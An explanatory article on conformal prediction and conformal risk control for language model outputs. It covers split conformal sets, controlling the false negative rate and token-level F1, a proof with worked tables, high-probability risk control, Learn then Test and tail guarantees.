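# Prediction sets for language model outputs that control false negative rate and token-level F1

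## What a prediction set for generated text is

A language model usually answers a question with one piece of text. A prediction set instead gives a collection of candidates for one input, such as several possible answers or a list of people a document may mention. Developers control the size of the sets by choosing one number, the threshold λ. They choose it using a calibration set, a few hundred or a few thousand examples with known answers that were not used to train the model. If they choose λ by the right rule, a theorem guarantees that the average error of the sets on new inputs of the same kind stays at or below a level chosen beforehand. The theorem holds for any model, but a poor model produces larger sets, which may be too large to use.

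The rules come from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics about two decades older than today's language models.

### Tokens and confidence scores

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Current vocabularies contain 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, according to *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025). At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the picked tokens.

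That product is the most obvious confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Longer answers tend to have lower products, so a common variant takes the logarithm and divides by the number of tokens. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) includes this variant in its comparison of confidence scores. A deeper problem is that the product measures the probability of one wording. If a model splits its probability between "Paris", "It is Paris" and "Paris, France", each gets a low score, although all three give the same answer. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) points out that a model can also give high probability to every token while remaining uncertain about the meaning of the answer. One remedy is semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how scattered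 the groups are. With five samples, it ranges from 0 bits, when all five agree, to 2.32 bits, when no two do.

One can also prompt the model to print a confidence percentage next to its answer, but how far to trust that percentage depends a great deal on the model. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and computed the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence scores 0.1875. The best two models reached 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105, but five of the 15 did worse than guessing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. In a smaller test on financial documents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) found that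 GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time, whereas Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it had only the relevant files to search. The test had just 41 questions, and its automatic grader tended to reject right answers in an unexpected format, so grading errors may explain part of GPT-5.6-sol's gap.

Even if the percentage were perfect, a user who reads "Lyon, 60%" would not know how the other 40% is distributed. It may all belong to one other answer, which would take a minute to check, or it may be spread over fifty. A prediction set shows the user the competing answers.

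### Split conformal prediction

The standard way to build such a set is split conformal prediction. It is easiest to understand with a fixed list of candidates, such as a multiple-choice question where the model assigns a probability to each option. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a four-step recipe.

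1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits input x badly. One minus the model's probability for y will do.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer on each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error rate the user accepts and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold λ.
4. For a new input, return every candidate whose score is at most λ.

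With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the position is 451. If the 451st score is 0.83, the system returns every option that the model gives a probability of at least 17%. It may return one option for an easy question and three for a hard one.

The guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that the set contains the correct answer:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is a new input, Y its correct answer and C(X) the set. The reason is a counting argument. Put the score of the new example's correct answer in a row with the 500 old scores. If nothing sets the new example apart from the old ones, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 501 positions. The set contains the correct answer exactly when the score lands at position 451 or lower, and the chance of that is 451/501, a hair above 90%. (Ties between scores can only push coverage up.) The argument never mentions how good the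 model is. It also gives a ceiling: without ties, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the method wastes very little once n is in the hundreds. With very few examples it breaks down in an honest way. For n = 8 and α = 0.1 the rule asks for the ninth of eight scores, and the convention, which *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026) spells out, is then to set the threshold to infinity and return everything.

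The one real assumption is exchangeability, which means that nothing sets the new example apart from the calibration examples. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define it as the property that every reordering of the examples has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. Questions that users ask this year may well not be exchangeable with calibration questions from last year.

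The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it holds on average over all inputs and all calibration sets one might have drawn. If a fifth of the questions are hard, a system that covers the correct answer on every easy question but only half of the hard ones still has 90% coverage, so a user with a hard question can't rely on the 90% figure.

The coverage guarantee holds even when the score is uninformative, but the resulting sets are useless. Angelopoulos and Bates raise the objection that a guarantee that holds for an arbitrarily bad model sounds too good to be true. If the scores are random noise, the procedure returns a random selection of candidates, large enough to include the correct one 90% of the time. Returning every candidate gives full coverage, so a coverage figure means little without the set size.

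As λ rises, candidates enter the set and none leaves. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, call sets with this property nested. Nesting lets a single number, λ, control the trade-off between set size and error.

### Why coverage fits text badly

Step 4 requires testing every candidate, which is impossible for free text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different strings of ten tokens, and answers can be much longer. Researchers have found two ways around this. One is to test only a shortlist proposed by another component. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses several hundred candidate answers that a model extracted from Wikipedia passages. The other is to sample answers from the language model one at a time and calibrate when to stop, as *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach,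 Fisch and colleagues, 2023) does. Either way, the set can contain only answers that were shortlisted or sampled, so if none of them is right, no threshold can produce a set that contains a right answer.

A question can have several correct answers, but split conformal prediction assumes one correct label per input. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, the reference answers to the question of where Barack Obama was born include "Hawaii", "Honolulu, Hawaii" and the name of the hospital. The answer "Honolulu" matches none of them exactly. One remedy keeps coverage as it is and loosens the test of correctness. Quach and colleagues give each prompt an admission function, a yes-or-no check of whether a generated answer is good enough, and ask that the set contain at least one answer that passes.

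A yes-or-no check doesn't account for answers that are partly right, which matters for text. "Honolulu" gives half of "Honolulu, Hawaii". A radiology report may contain a correct finding alongside an invented one. A list with nine of ten side effects is much better than a list with two of ten, but if the test is whether the list is complete, coverage counts both as equal failures.

A graded loss measures how badly a set fails on one example, on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk is the expected loss on a new example. Miscoverage, the chance that the set misses the correct answer, is the special case in which the loss is always 0 or 1. Conformal risk control, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, bounds the risk for any bounded loss that never rises as the set grows.

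The most important losses for text are based on four measures. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct. Recall is the share of correct items that the system returned. The false negative rate (FNR) is one minus recall, so a set that contains four of the five people in a document has an FNR of 0.2. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), and is high only if both are high.

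For short answers, evaluators compute F1 on tokens. They treat the answer and the reference as bags of words and count the overlap. If the reference is "Honolulu, Hawaii", the answer "Honolulu" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Its F1 is therefore 2/3, whereas its exact-match score would be 0.

### Three different objects with the same name

Researchers use "prediction set" for at least three things, and a guarantee about one of them does not transfer to the others.

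In a set of whole answers, each member is a complete response to the input. The user expects to find one good answer in the set and discard the rest. Examples include the shortlist of answers about Obama's birthplace and a batch of alternative radiology reports for one X-ray.

A set of parts is different because several or all of its members can be correct together, as with the names in a contract, the diagnoses that apply to a patient or the sentences of a summary. The FNR suits this case, since the risk is that the set omits correct parts. Sometimes the greater risk is including wrong ones. Quach and colleagues also identify the components of a long answer that are likely to be correct on their own, so a radiologist might keep the sentence about an enlarged heart and distrust the one about fluid in the lungs. Related methods split a response into separate claims and delete the doubtful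 ones. Each additional claim raises the chance of an error, so a smaller set is safer. However, *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) objects that such filtering often leaves the response incomplete or unhelpful.

A prediction set for a single step of generation contains possible next tokens. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023) applies split conformal prediction to the pool from which the model draws its next word. The candidates at this step can be listed, though the lists can be long. Kotla and Kotla calibrated sets to 90% coverage for a small model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and the sets averaged 847 tokens. Restricting the vocabulary and sharpening the probabilities cut the average to 4.3. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the smaller set contained "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". The last three tokens begin longer phrases that also name Paris,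 so their inclusion doesn't reflect uncertainty about the capital.

Those figures call for some caution. Kotla and Kotla measured 76.4% coverage with the sharpening alone, but a correct split conformal procedure with 3,000 calibration examples should almost never fall that far below 90%, whatever score it uses. They also tuned the sharpening on the calibration set, which the theorem does not allow.

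Even a flawless coverage guarantee for next tokens would ensure little about whole answers. If each set contained the right token 90% of the time and the misses were independent, all ten sets for a ten-token answer would contain the right token only about 35% of the time. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024) also notes that coverage can't be measured while a model writes freely, because free writing has no true next token. Measuring it requires feeding the model a reference text and checking at each step whether the set contains the token that follows.

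In work on risk control, a "token-level" loss scores a finished answer by the tokens it shares with a reference. It is unrelated to next-token prediction, and the prediction set it evaluates contains whole answers.

### A short history

Bates and colleagues trace sets with a statistical guarantee to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, which contain a desired share of a population with high probability. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999, according to the historical notes of Angelopoulos and Bates. Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou and Vovk developed the split version in 2002, and Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal prediction" in 2003.

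For a long time the guarantee was about coverage. In 2021 Bates and colleagues extended it to any loss that never rises as the set grows. In their opening example, a brain scan, leaving a stroke off the list of diagnoses gives a loss of 100, while leaving off "normal" gives a loss of 0.1. They guarantee that the risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. Conformal risk control, introduced in 2022, bounds the risk on average over calibration sets. This guarantee is weaker, but the rule for choosing λ is simpler and reduces exactly to split conformal prediction when the loss is miscoverage. Its examples included the FNR for image labels and tumour outlines, and token-level F1 for answers to questions. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) addresses systems that pass a query through several stages, where a check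 at each stage does not by itself guarantee the risk of the whole system.

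## How the guarantee is proved

Conformal risk control looks at how the average calibration loss falls as the sets grow, and stops when that average is low enough. Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on example i at threshold λ, R̂(λ) for the average of these losses over the n calibration examples, and B for the largest value the loss can take (1 for the FNR). The rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues is to choose the smallest λ for which

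(n/(n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The left side equals the sum of the n losses plus B, divided by n + 1. In effect, the developer adds one fictitious example with the worst possible loss and requires the average over all n + 1 to be at most α. If no λ passes, the developer uses λmax, which gives the largest sets.

Call the chosen threshold λ̂. The theorem is that the loss on a new example satisfies

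E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α,

where the expectation runs over both the calibration examples and the new one. It needs the n + 1 examples to be exchangeable, the loss never to rise as λ grows, B to be finite, and the largest set to have a loss of at most α. There is also a technical condition, right-continuity: where a loss drops at some λ, the lower value must already apply at that λ. Sets of the form "every listed candidate with a score of at most λ" meet it automatically.

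### An example with nine documents

Suppose a system lists the people a document mentions, the loss is the FNR, and a developer has labelled nine documents. With n = 9, B = 1 and α = 0.3, the rule requires (sum of losses + 1)/10 ≤ 0.3, so the nine losses may sum to at most 2.0. Here are invented losses at three values of λ.

| Document | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
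| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 3.50 | 2.30 | 1.65 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.256 | 0.183 |
| (Sum + 1)/10 | 0.450 | 0.330 | 0.265 |

If these are the only settings available, the developer must choose λ = 0.9. With nine documents, the rule allows an average loss of at most 0.222, so the middle setting fails even though its average of 0.256 is below 0.3. The rule is equivalent to R̂(λ) ≤ α − (B − α)/n, so the correction shrinks quickly as n grows. With 2,500 examples, the average loss may reach about 0.2997.

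The same formula sets a minimum number of examples. Even if all nine losses were zero, the left side would be 1/10, so at α = 0.05 no setting passes and the system returns the largest set for every input. This happens whenever α is below B/(n + 1). A developer who wants α = 0.01 therefore needs at least 99 labelled examples, and with exactly 99, the loss has to be zero on every one.

### The proof, step by step

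The proof starts from a threshold λ′, the smallest λ at which the average of all n + 1 true losses, including the new example's, is at most α. Nobody can compute λ′, because the new example's loss depends on its right answer, which is unknown.

1. λ′ is never larger than λ̂. The real rule puts B in the slot for the new example, while the imagined rule puts the true loss there, which is at most B. So every λ that passes the real test also passes the imagined one. If no λ passes the real test, λ̂ is λmax, and λ′ can't be larger than that.
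2. The new example's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ′. Monotonicity enters here: λ̂ is at least as large as λ′, and a larger λ never makes the loss worse.
3. The expected loss at λ′ is at most α. Exchangeability enters here. To compute λ′, one needs the pile of n + 1 examples but not the knowledge of which one is new. Given the pile, each example is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss of the new one is the average over the pile, and λ′ keeps that average at or below α. Since this is true of every pile, it is true on average over piles.

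Putting steps 2 and 3 together gives E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ E[Lₙ₊₁(λ′)] ≤ α.

Step 3 can't be applied to λ̂ directly, because λ̂ depends on which example is the new one. Suppose the table had a tenth document, with losses of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20. The ten losses would then sum to 3.90, 2.50 and 1.85, so λ′ is 0.7, where they average 0.25. Each document can take a turn as the new one, with the other nine used for calibration. When document 3 or document 8 is the new one, the other nine losses sum to 2.0 at λ = 0.7, so λ̂ is 0.7. In the other eight turns, λ̂ is 0.9.

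The rule is most lenient when the new document is hard, because removing a hard document from the calibration set makes the remaining set look easier. The fictitious example with loss B compensates for this. Over the ten turns, the new document's loss averages 0.185, below both the 0.25 at λ′ and the permitted 0.3.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) separates two previously combined parts of the proof. The first concerns stability, meaning how much the average loss on an example increases when the algorithm chooses λ without that example instead of with it. For a monotone loss, this average loss doesn't increase (0.185 against 0.25 above). The second part shows that any sufficiently stable algorithm controls the risk, whatever the loss. If a loss can increase with λ, step 2 fails and the plain rule has no guarantee.

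### Why the largest set must be good enough

λ′ exists only if some setting brings the average loss down to α, and falling back on λmax is safe only if the largest set is itself acceptable. Hence the condition that the largest set have a loss of at most α. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to the design of automatic controllers, requires it of every possible observation, so that the chosen α is attainable.

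*ReCIRC* (2026) points out that the full label set, or the whole response space, has no false negatives, so the FNR meets the condition when the largest set is one of these. For free text, the largest set is only the full shortlist or sample, which can have false negatives, so the condition can fail. One fix is to make the last setting one that cannot fail, such as giving the entire source document to a human reader.

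### How close the risk comes to α

A lower bound limits how far below α the expected loss can fall:

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≥ α − 2B/(n + 1).

The lower bound on the expected loss holds when the examples are independent draws from one source, the losses are not negative, and no loss has a positive chance of jumping at any fixed λ. With n = 2,500 calibration examples, a maximum loss of B = 1 and a target of α = 0.3, the expected loss lies between 0.2992 and 0.3.

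One of the two B/(n + 1) terms comes from the fictitious example. The other arises because the average loss falls in steps as candidates enter the sets, and the step that reaches the target may take the loss below it. Under the no-jump condition, no two examples' losses drop at the same λ, so a single step changes the average only a little. Angelopoulos and colleagues also construct a loss for which the gap is arbitrarily close to 2B/(n + 1), so the factor of 2 cannot be improved in general.

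For set size, this means that the rule adds no more extra candidates than it takes to lower the average loss by 0.0008. That number depends on how steep the loss curve is. If one more candidate per question lowers the average loss by 0.01, the excess is less than a tenth of a candidate per question. If the curve is nearly flat, because almost all the candidates now entering are wrong, the excess may be many candidates per question. The bound only compares thresholds on the same score, so it doesn't cover the gain from a better score, which might halve the size of the sets.

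With nine examples the gap can be as large as 0.2. With a coarse grid, like the three settings in the table, the losses of many examples can drop at once. This bound on the gap then no longer applies, but the risk still stays at or below α.

### Split conformal prediction as a special case

When the loss is miscoverage, the rule gives the split conformal threshold. With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the rule requires (number of misses + 1)/501 ≤ 0.1, which allows at most 49 misses. The smallest λ that meets this limit is the 451st smallest score.

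The lower bound here, α − 1/(n + 1), is slightly better, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the improvement an oddity of the binary loss without practical importance. In general, one cannot reverse the reduction and rewrite a bound on a graded loss as a bound on coverage.

### Unlucky calibration sets

The theorem's guarantee is an average over calibration sets, but the developer has only one. If that set happens to contain easy examples, the rule picks too small a λ, and the risk stays above α while that λ is in use.

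The risk from a single calibration set often exceeds the target α. In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, Snell and Griffiths (2025) randomly split MS-COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects they show, 10,000 times, using 1,000 photographs for calibration and 3,952 for testing. Conformal risk control exceeded the target FNR in 43.76% of the splits. The theorem allows this because a risk centred just below α will land above α nearly half the time. With very few calibration examples, the correction is larger, so the average risk is further below α and the risk exceeds α less often. In a simulation with n = 10 and α = 0.4, the risk averaged 0.336 and exceeded the target in 20.92% of trials.

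The risk can exceed the target often and still exceed it only slightly. In an experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues on the same collection, with 4,000 calibration photographs and α = 0.1, the measured risk averaged 0.0996 with a standard deviation of 0.0052. A typical bad draw of calibration photographs therefore meant missing 10.5% of the objects instead of 10%. With a hundred examples, the spread would be several times wider, and the excess might well matter to a developer.

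### Risk-controlling prediction sets

The older method of Bates and colleagues deals with unlucky draws directly. Let R(λ) be the true risk at a fixed λ, which only an endless supply of new examples would reveal. The guarantee is

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

so with δ = 0.1, at most one calibration set in ten leads to a threshold whose risk is above α. δ has nothing to do with individual inputs.

The method needs an upper confidence bound on the risk at each λ, a number that exceeds the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality and adds a margin to the average calibration loss (for B = 1):

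R̂(λ) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

The rule picks the smallest λ such that this bound is below α there and at every larger λ.

Because the risk is monotone in λ, the rule can search many values of λ with a bound that is reliable only for one value at a time. Assume for simplicity that the true risk falls continuously as λ increases, and let λ* be the point where it equals α. The rule selects a λ with risk above α only if that λ is below λ*. But then the bound at λ* must have been below the true risk there, which is α. The bound fails at this one fixed point with probability at most δ.

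Protecting against an unrepresentative calibration sample requires keeping the average calibration loss below α by some margin. The table gives the highest average calibration loss that each rule accepts when α = 0.3 and δ = 0.1.

| Calibration examples | Conformal risk control | Risk-controlling sets, Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.222 | none |
| 100 | 0.293 | 0.193 |
| 1,000 | 0.2993 | 0.266 |
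| 2,500 | 0.2997 | 0.279 |

The left-hand margin shrinks like 1/n and the right-hand margin like 1/√n, so a developer needs four times as many labels to halve the right-hand margin. That margin grows slowly as the required confidence increases, because δ is inside a logarithm. With 2,500 examples, going from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.01 lowers the accepted average from 0.279 to 0.270.

In Snell and Griffiths's experiment, risk-controlling sets with the Hoeffding margin never exceeded the target risk, and they averaged 3.57 labels, compared with 2.93 for conformal risk control. This difference overstates how much larger risk-controlling sets need to be, because Bates and colleagues present the simple Hoeffding margin only as an illustration. They recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is much tighter when losses vary little from example to example.

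Snell and Griffiths's own method falls between the two. Conformal risk control gives the n calibration losses and the fictitious loss B equal weights of 1/(n + 1). Snell and Griffiths instead draw the weights at random from a flat Dirichlet distribution, whose average is equal weights, and pick the smallest λ at which 95% of the draws give a weighted average of at most α. The sets averaged 3.04 labels per photograph, about a tenth of a label more than with conformal risk control, and the risk exceeded the target in 5.11% of splits, close to the intended 5%.

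Angelopoulos and colleagues argue for the guarantee in expectation because they find it more efficient and simpler. On outlines of polyps in images of the gut, with 25 to 300 calibration images, the risk of their rule came 50% closer to α than that of risk-controlling sets, even when those sets used δ = 0.5. They also consider a guarantee with two parameters harder to explain to people who aren't statisticians. Still, they grant that high-probability control is attractive to anyone who needs the risk to be below α and not merely centred there. A team that recalibrates every week gets something like the average that the expectation describes, but a hospital that calibrates once and uses the same threshold for a year does not, so high-probability control is worth the loss of efficiency there.

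### Learn then Test

Both rules so far rely on a single threshold and a monotone loss. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) drops both requirements by treating the choice of λ as hypothesis testing. The developer lists a finite number of settings in advance. For each setting λⱼ, the null hypothesis is that the setting is unsafe, meaning R(λⱼ) > α, and rejecting the hypothesis certifies the setting.

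A p-value measures the evidence against each hypothesis. It is small when the calibration loss is lower than an unsafe setting would plausibly produce. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple p-value, again from Hoeffding's inequality. It equals exp(−2n(α − R̂)²) when the average loss R̂ is below α, and 1 otherwise. With n = 100 and α = 0.3, an average loss of 0.20 gives a p-value of 0.135, and 0.19 gives 0.089. For a single test at δ = 0.1, only the second is small enough to reject the hypothesis.

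Testing more settings increases the chance of certifying an unsafe one by luck. The method must keep the probability of at least one such mistake, called the family-wise error rate, at or below δ. The Bonferroni correction does this by requiring each p-value to be at most δ divided by the number of settings. With 100 settings, that limit is 0.001, and the average loss in the example would have to fall to about 0.114 to meet it.

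Fixed-sequence testing is usually much less wasteful. The developer orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, normally with the safest first, then tests each at the full level δ and stops at the first one that fails. This needs no correction for multiple testing because the procedure can certify an unsafe setting only if it certifies the earliest unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that mistake is at most δ. The order affects how many settings are certified but not whether the certificates are valid.

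With probability at least 1 − δ, all certified settings are safe simultaneously. The developer can therefore choose any of them, for example the one with the smallest sets on the same calibration data, without weakening the guarantee.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method where one threshold isn't enough. Its system checks medical summaries written by a language model and shows clinicians source sentences that the summary seems to have left out. A sentence must pass two cut-offs, one for importance and one for absence from the summary, chosen from 441 possible pairs. The loss is the share of true omissions that the system misses, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.05. The p-value is at least (1 − α)ⁿ even if the loss is zero on every calibration document, so the method can't certify any pair with fewer than 19 documents. Conformal risk control with a single threshold could choose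 a threshold other than its fallback with 6 documents, since 1/7 is below 0.15.

When calibrated on 15 documents, the system fell back on showing clinicians the whole source. With 25, it certified at least one pair in every repetition, and adding more documents mainly reduced how much clinicians had to read. For notes about a patient's hospital stay, which averaged about 115 sentences, clinicians would have had to review 99 sentences after calibration on 25 documents and 79 after calibration on 100.

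Bedi and colleagues also compared the certified choice with a method that applies the conformal risk control formula to all 441 pairs and picks the passing pair with the fewest sentences for review. This method has no guarantee because it searches two dimensions after seeing the data. Certification added 8 to 9% to the number of sentences for review on three collections of long documents and 58% on doctor–patient conversations. On short radiology reports it multiplied the number by 2.5, though only from 0.8 sentences per report to 2.1. Part of the increase comes from stopping at the first failed test rather than from δ itself. Over 100 random splits, the certified choice exceeded α on the test documents in 4% of splits for the conversations and in none for the other four collections.

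## Which losses can be controlled: false negative rate, token-level F1 and others

Conformal risk control works for any bounded loss that never increases as the prediction set grows. The developer has to choose the loss carefully, because a system with a risk of 0.1 under one loss can have an unacceptably high risk under another.

### The false negative rate

For a set of parts, such as the people a document names, the FNR loss on one example is

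L = 1 − |Y ∩ C(X)| / |Y|,

where Y is the set of true items, C(X) is the returned set and the bars count members. Suppose a court document names Adams, Baker, Chen and Diaz, and the system returns Adams, Chen, Diaz and London. Three of the four true items are in the set, so the loss is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Adding Baker would bring it down to 0. Adding ten more wrong names would leave it at 0.25. A new member can only increase the number of true items found, which is why the loss is monotone, and it is also why wrong members are free.

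The guarantee bounds the average of these per-document shares, which can differ a lot from the share of all names that the system misses. For example, nine documents might name one person each and a tenth might name 100. If the system finds the nine and misses 30 of the hundred, its average loss is 0.03, but it has missed 30 of 109 names, or 28%. A developer who cares about the total can use the number of missed names in each document as the loss, capped at, say, 50 and divided by 50 to keep it between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest passing an unbounded loss through an increasing function that levels off, such as the inverse tangent. Both methods shrink very large losses, so a bound on the average transformed loss doesn't bound the average original loss.

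The false negative rate is undefined for documents with no true items, because the formula divides zero by zero. The loss for these documents can be set to 0, since the system missed nothing, but this weakens the guarantee for the other documents. If half the documents name nobody, an average loss of 0.1 over all documents allows an average of 0.2 over those that name someone. Calibrating only on documents with at least one true item avoids this problem, and the guarantee then covers new documents of that kind.

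### Token-level F1 of the best answer

For a set of whole answers to a question, Angelopoulos and colleagues compare every answer in the set with every reference answer and keep the best match:

L = 1 − max F1(a, c),

where the maximum runs over references a in Y and answers c in C(X). The comparison ignores word order, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Suppose the set contains only "Honolulu" and the only reference is "Honolulu, Hawaii". Precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 2/3 and the loss is 1/3. If "Honolulu" were also a reference, the loss would be 0. The loss on a question therefore depends partly on how many acceptable phrasings the annotators wrote down.

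*Conformal Risk Control* calls F1 the "geometric average" of precision and recall, which appears to be a slip for the harmonic mean. In one of the paper's examples, the answer "jesus" has precision 1 and recall 1/2 against the reference "Jesus Christ". The geometric mean of those values is 0.71 and the harmonic mean is 0.67. The paper gives an F1 of 0.66, which fits the harmonic mean cut off after two decimals. The harmonic mean is also the standard definition, and the documentation of PrimeQA, a question-answering toolkit, gives it for Natural Questions, the collection of questions that the paper uses.

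The loss depends on the maximum F1 over the answers in the set, so adding wrong answers can't raise it. Once "Honolulu, Hawaii" is in the set, it stays there as λ grows, and a set with that answer and 25 wrong ones has a loss of 0. The precision term in F1 penalises extra words within an answer but not extra answers in the set. "F1 of at least 0.7" is therefore a statement about one member of the set, and the user still has to work out which one. The sets are kept small only by the rule of picking the smallest λ that passes.

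Token overlap can also give credit to wrong answers. Another question in the paper is when the UK banned cigarette advertising on television, and the reference is "1 August 1965". The wrong answer "1 August 1964" shares two of its three tokens with the reference, so its F1 is 2/3, the same as for the correct answer "Honolulu". *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence* (2022) lists "a false impression of graduality" among the limitations of the measure.

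### Averages and tails

Angelopoulos and colleagues set α = 0.3 for this loss after checking by hand which level reliably gave approximately correct answers. The theorem then guarantees that the best answer in the set has an F1 of at least 0.7 on average. Two very different systems could meet this bound. The first gives a best answer that scores 0.7 on every question, perhaps because it lacks a surname or a year. The second produces sets that contain a perfect answer 70% of the time and otherwise contain nothing that shares a token with any reference. Most users would much prefer the first system.

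The alternative is to bound how often the loss is bad. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, do this for summaries that consist of sentences copied from the source. They want a summary to keep at least a fraction β of the important sentences with probability at least 1 − α:

P(recall ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α.

This is a tail guarantee, whereas a bound on the expected FNR controls the mean. Each implies a loose version of the other.

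To get from the mean to the tail, start from the fact that recall falls below β exactly when the FNR loss exceeds 1 − β. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a value when its mean is small. If the expected loss is at most α, then

P(recall < β) ≤ α/(1 − β).

In the other direction, suppose the tail guarantee holds. On the documents where it succeeds, the loss is at most 1 − β. On the rest, whose share is at most α, the loss is at most 1. The expected loss is largest when the failures use up their whole allowance, which gives

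expected FNR ≤ (1 − α)(1 − β) + α.

With α = 0.1 in both guarantees, the conversions come out as follows.

| β | Share of documents with recall of at least β, if expected FNR ≤ 0.1 | Expected FNR, if recall is at least β with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at least 80% | at most 0.55 |
| 0.8 | at least 50% | at most 0.28 |
| 0.9 | no useful bound | at most 0.19 |
| 1.0 | no useful bound | at most 0.10 |

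These worst cases are attainable. If half the documents have recall just under 0.8 and the other half have perfect recall, the expected FNR is about 0.1 and the 50% in the table is exact. A developer who wanted recall of at least 0.8 on 90% of documents and relied on Markov's inequality would have to lower the expected FNR to 0.02, probably by using far larger sets than the goal requires.

It is much more efficient to calibrate for the tail directly, using a new loss that equals 1 when the original loss exceeds a tolerance t and 0 otherwise. If the original loss never rises with λ, neither does the new one, so the standard rule applies without change. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this quantile risk control, because it keeps a chosen quantile of the original loss at or below t. The same method turns F1 into a yes-or-no admission test. With t = 0.3, the average loss becomes the share of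 questions for which no answer in the set reaches an F1 of 0.7.

Kuwahara and colleagues derive the same rule differently. Their system gives every sentence an importance score and keeps those that score at least q, so a higher q means a shorter summary. For each calibration document, they find the highest q at which the summary still keeps a fraction β of the important sentences. If a document has four important sentences with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, this q is 0.6 for β = 0.75 and 0.3 for β = 1. They then sort these values over the n calibration documents and use the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th lowest as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 documents and α = 0.1, this is the tenth lowest. Nine calibration documents fall short of the recall target at that cut-off, and (9 + 1)/101 is just below 0.1, as conformal risk control requires. If no two values tie, the probability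 that a new summary meets the recall target lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), here between 90% and 91%.

For the nine invented documents from the proof section, the choice between controlling the mean and controlling the tail changes which λ is selected. With α = 0.3, the bound on expected FNR led to λ = 0.9. Suppose the developer instead wants recall of at least 0.5 with probability 0.7, which allows two failures among the nine documents. At λ = 0.5, the smallest of the three settings, only documents 3 and 4 have a loss above 0.5, so this setting passes. If the developer wants recall of at least 0.8, three documents still fail at λ = 0.9, and none of the settings passes.

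The weakness of a tail guarantee is that it ignores how far a document's loss is from the threshold. At λ = 0.5, document 3 has a loss of 1, meaning the system found none of the people in it, but this counts the same as a recall of 0.49. Improving a document's recall from 0.5 to 0.9 also makes no difference. The mean is the better target if each missed item does roughly the same harm, while the tail is better if a summary is useless once it omits more than a few important sentences.

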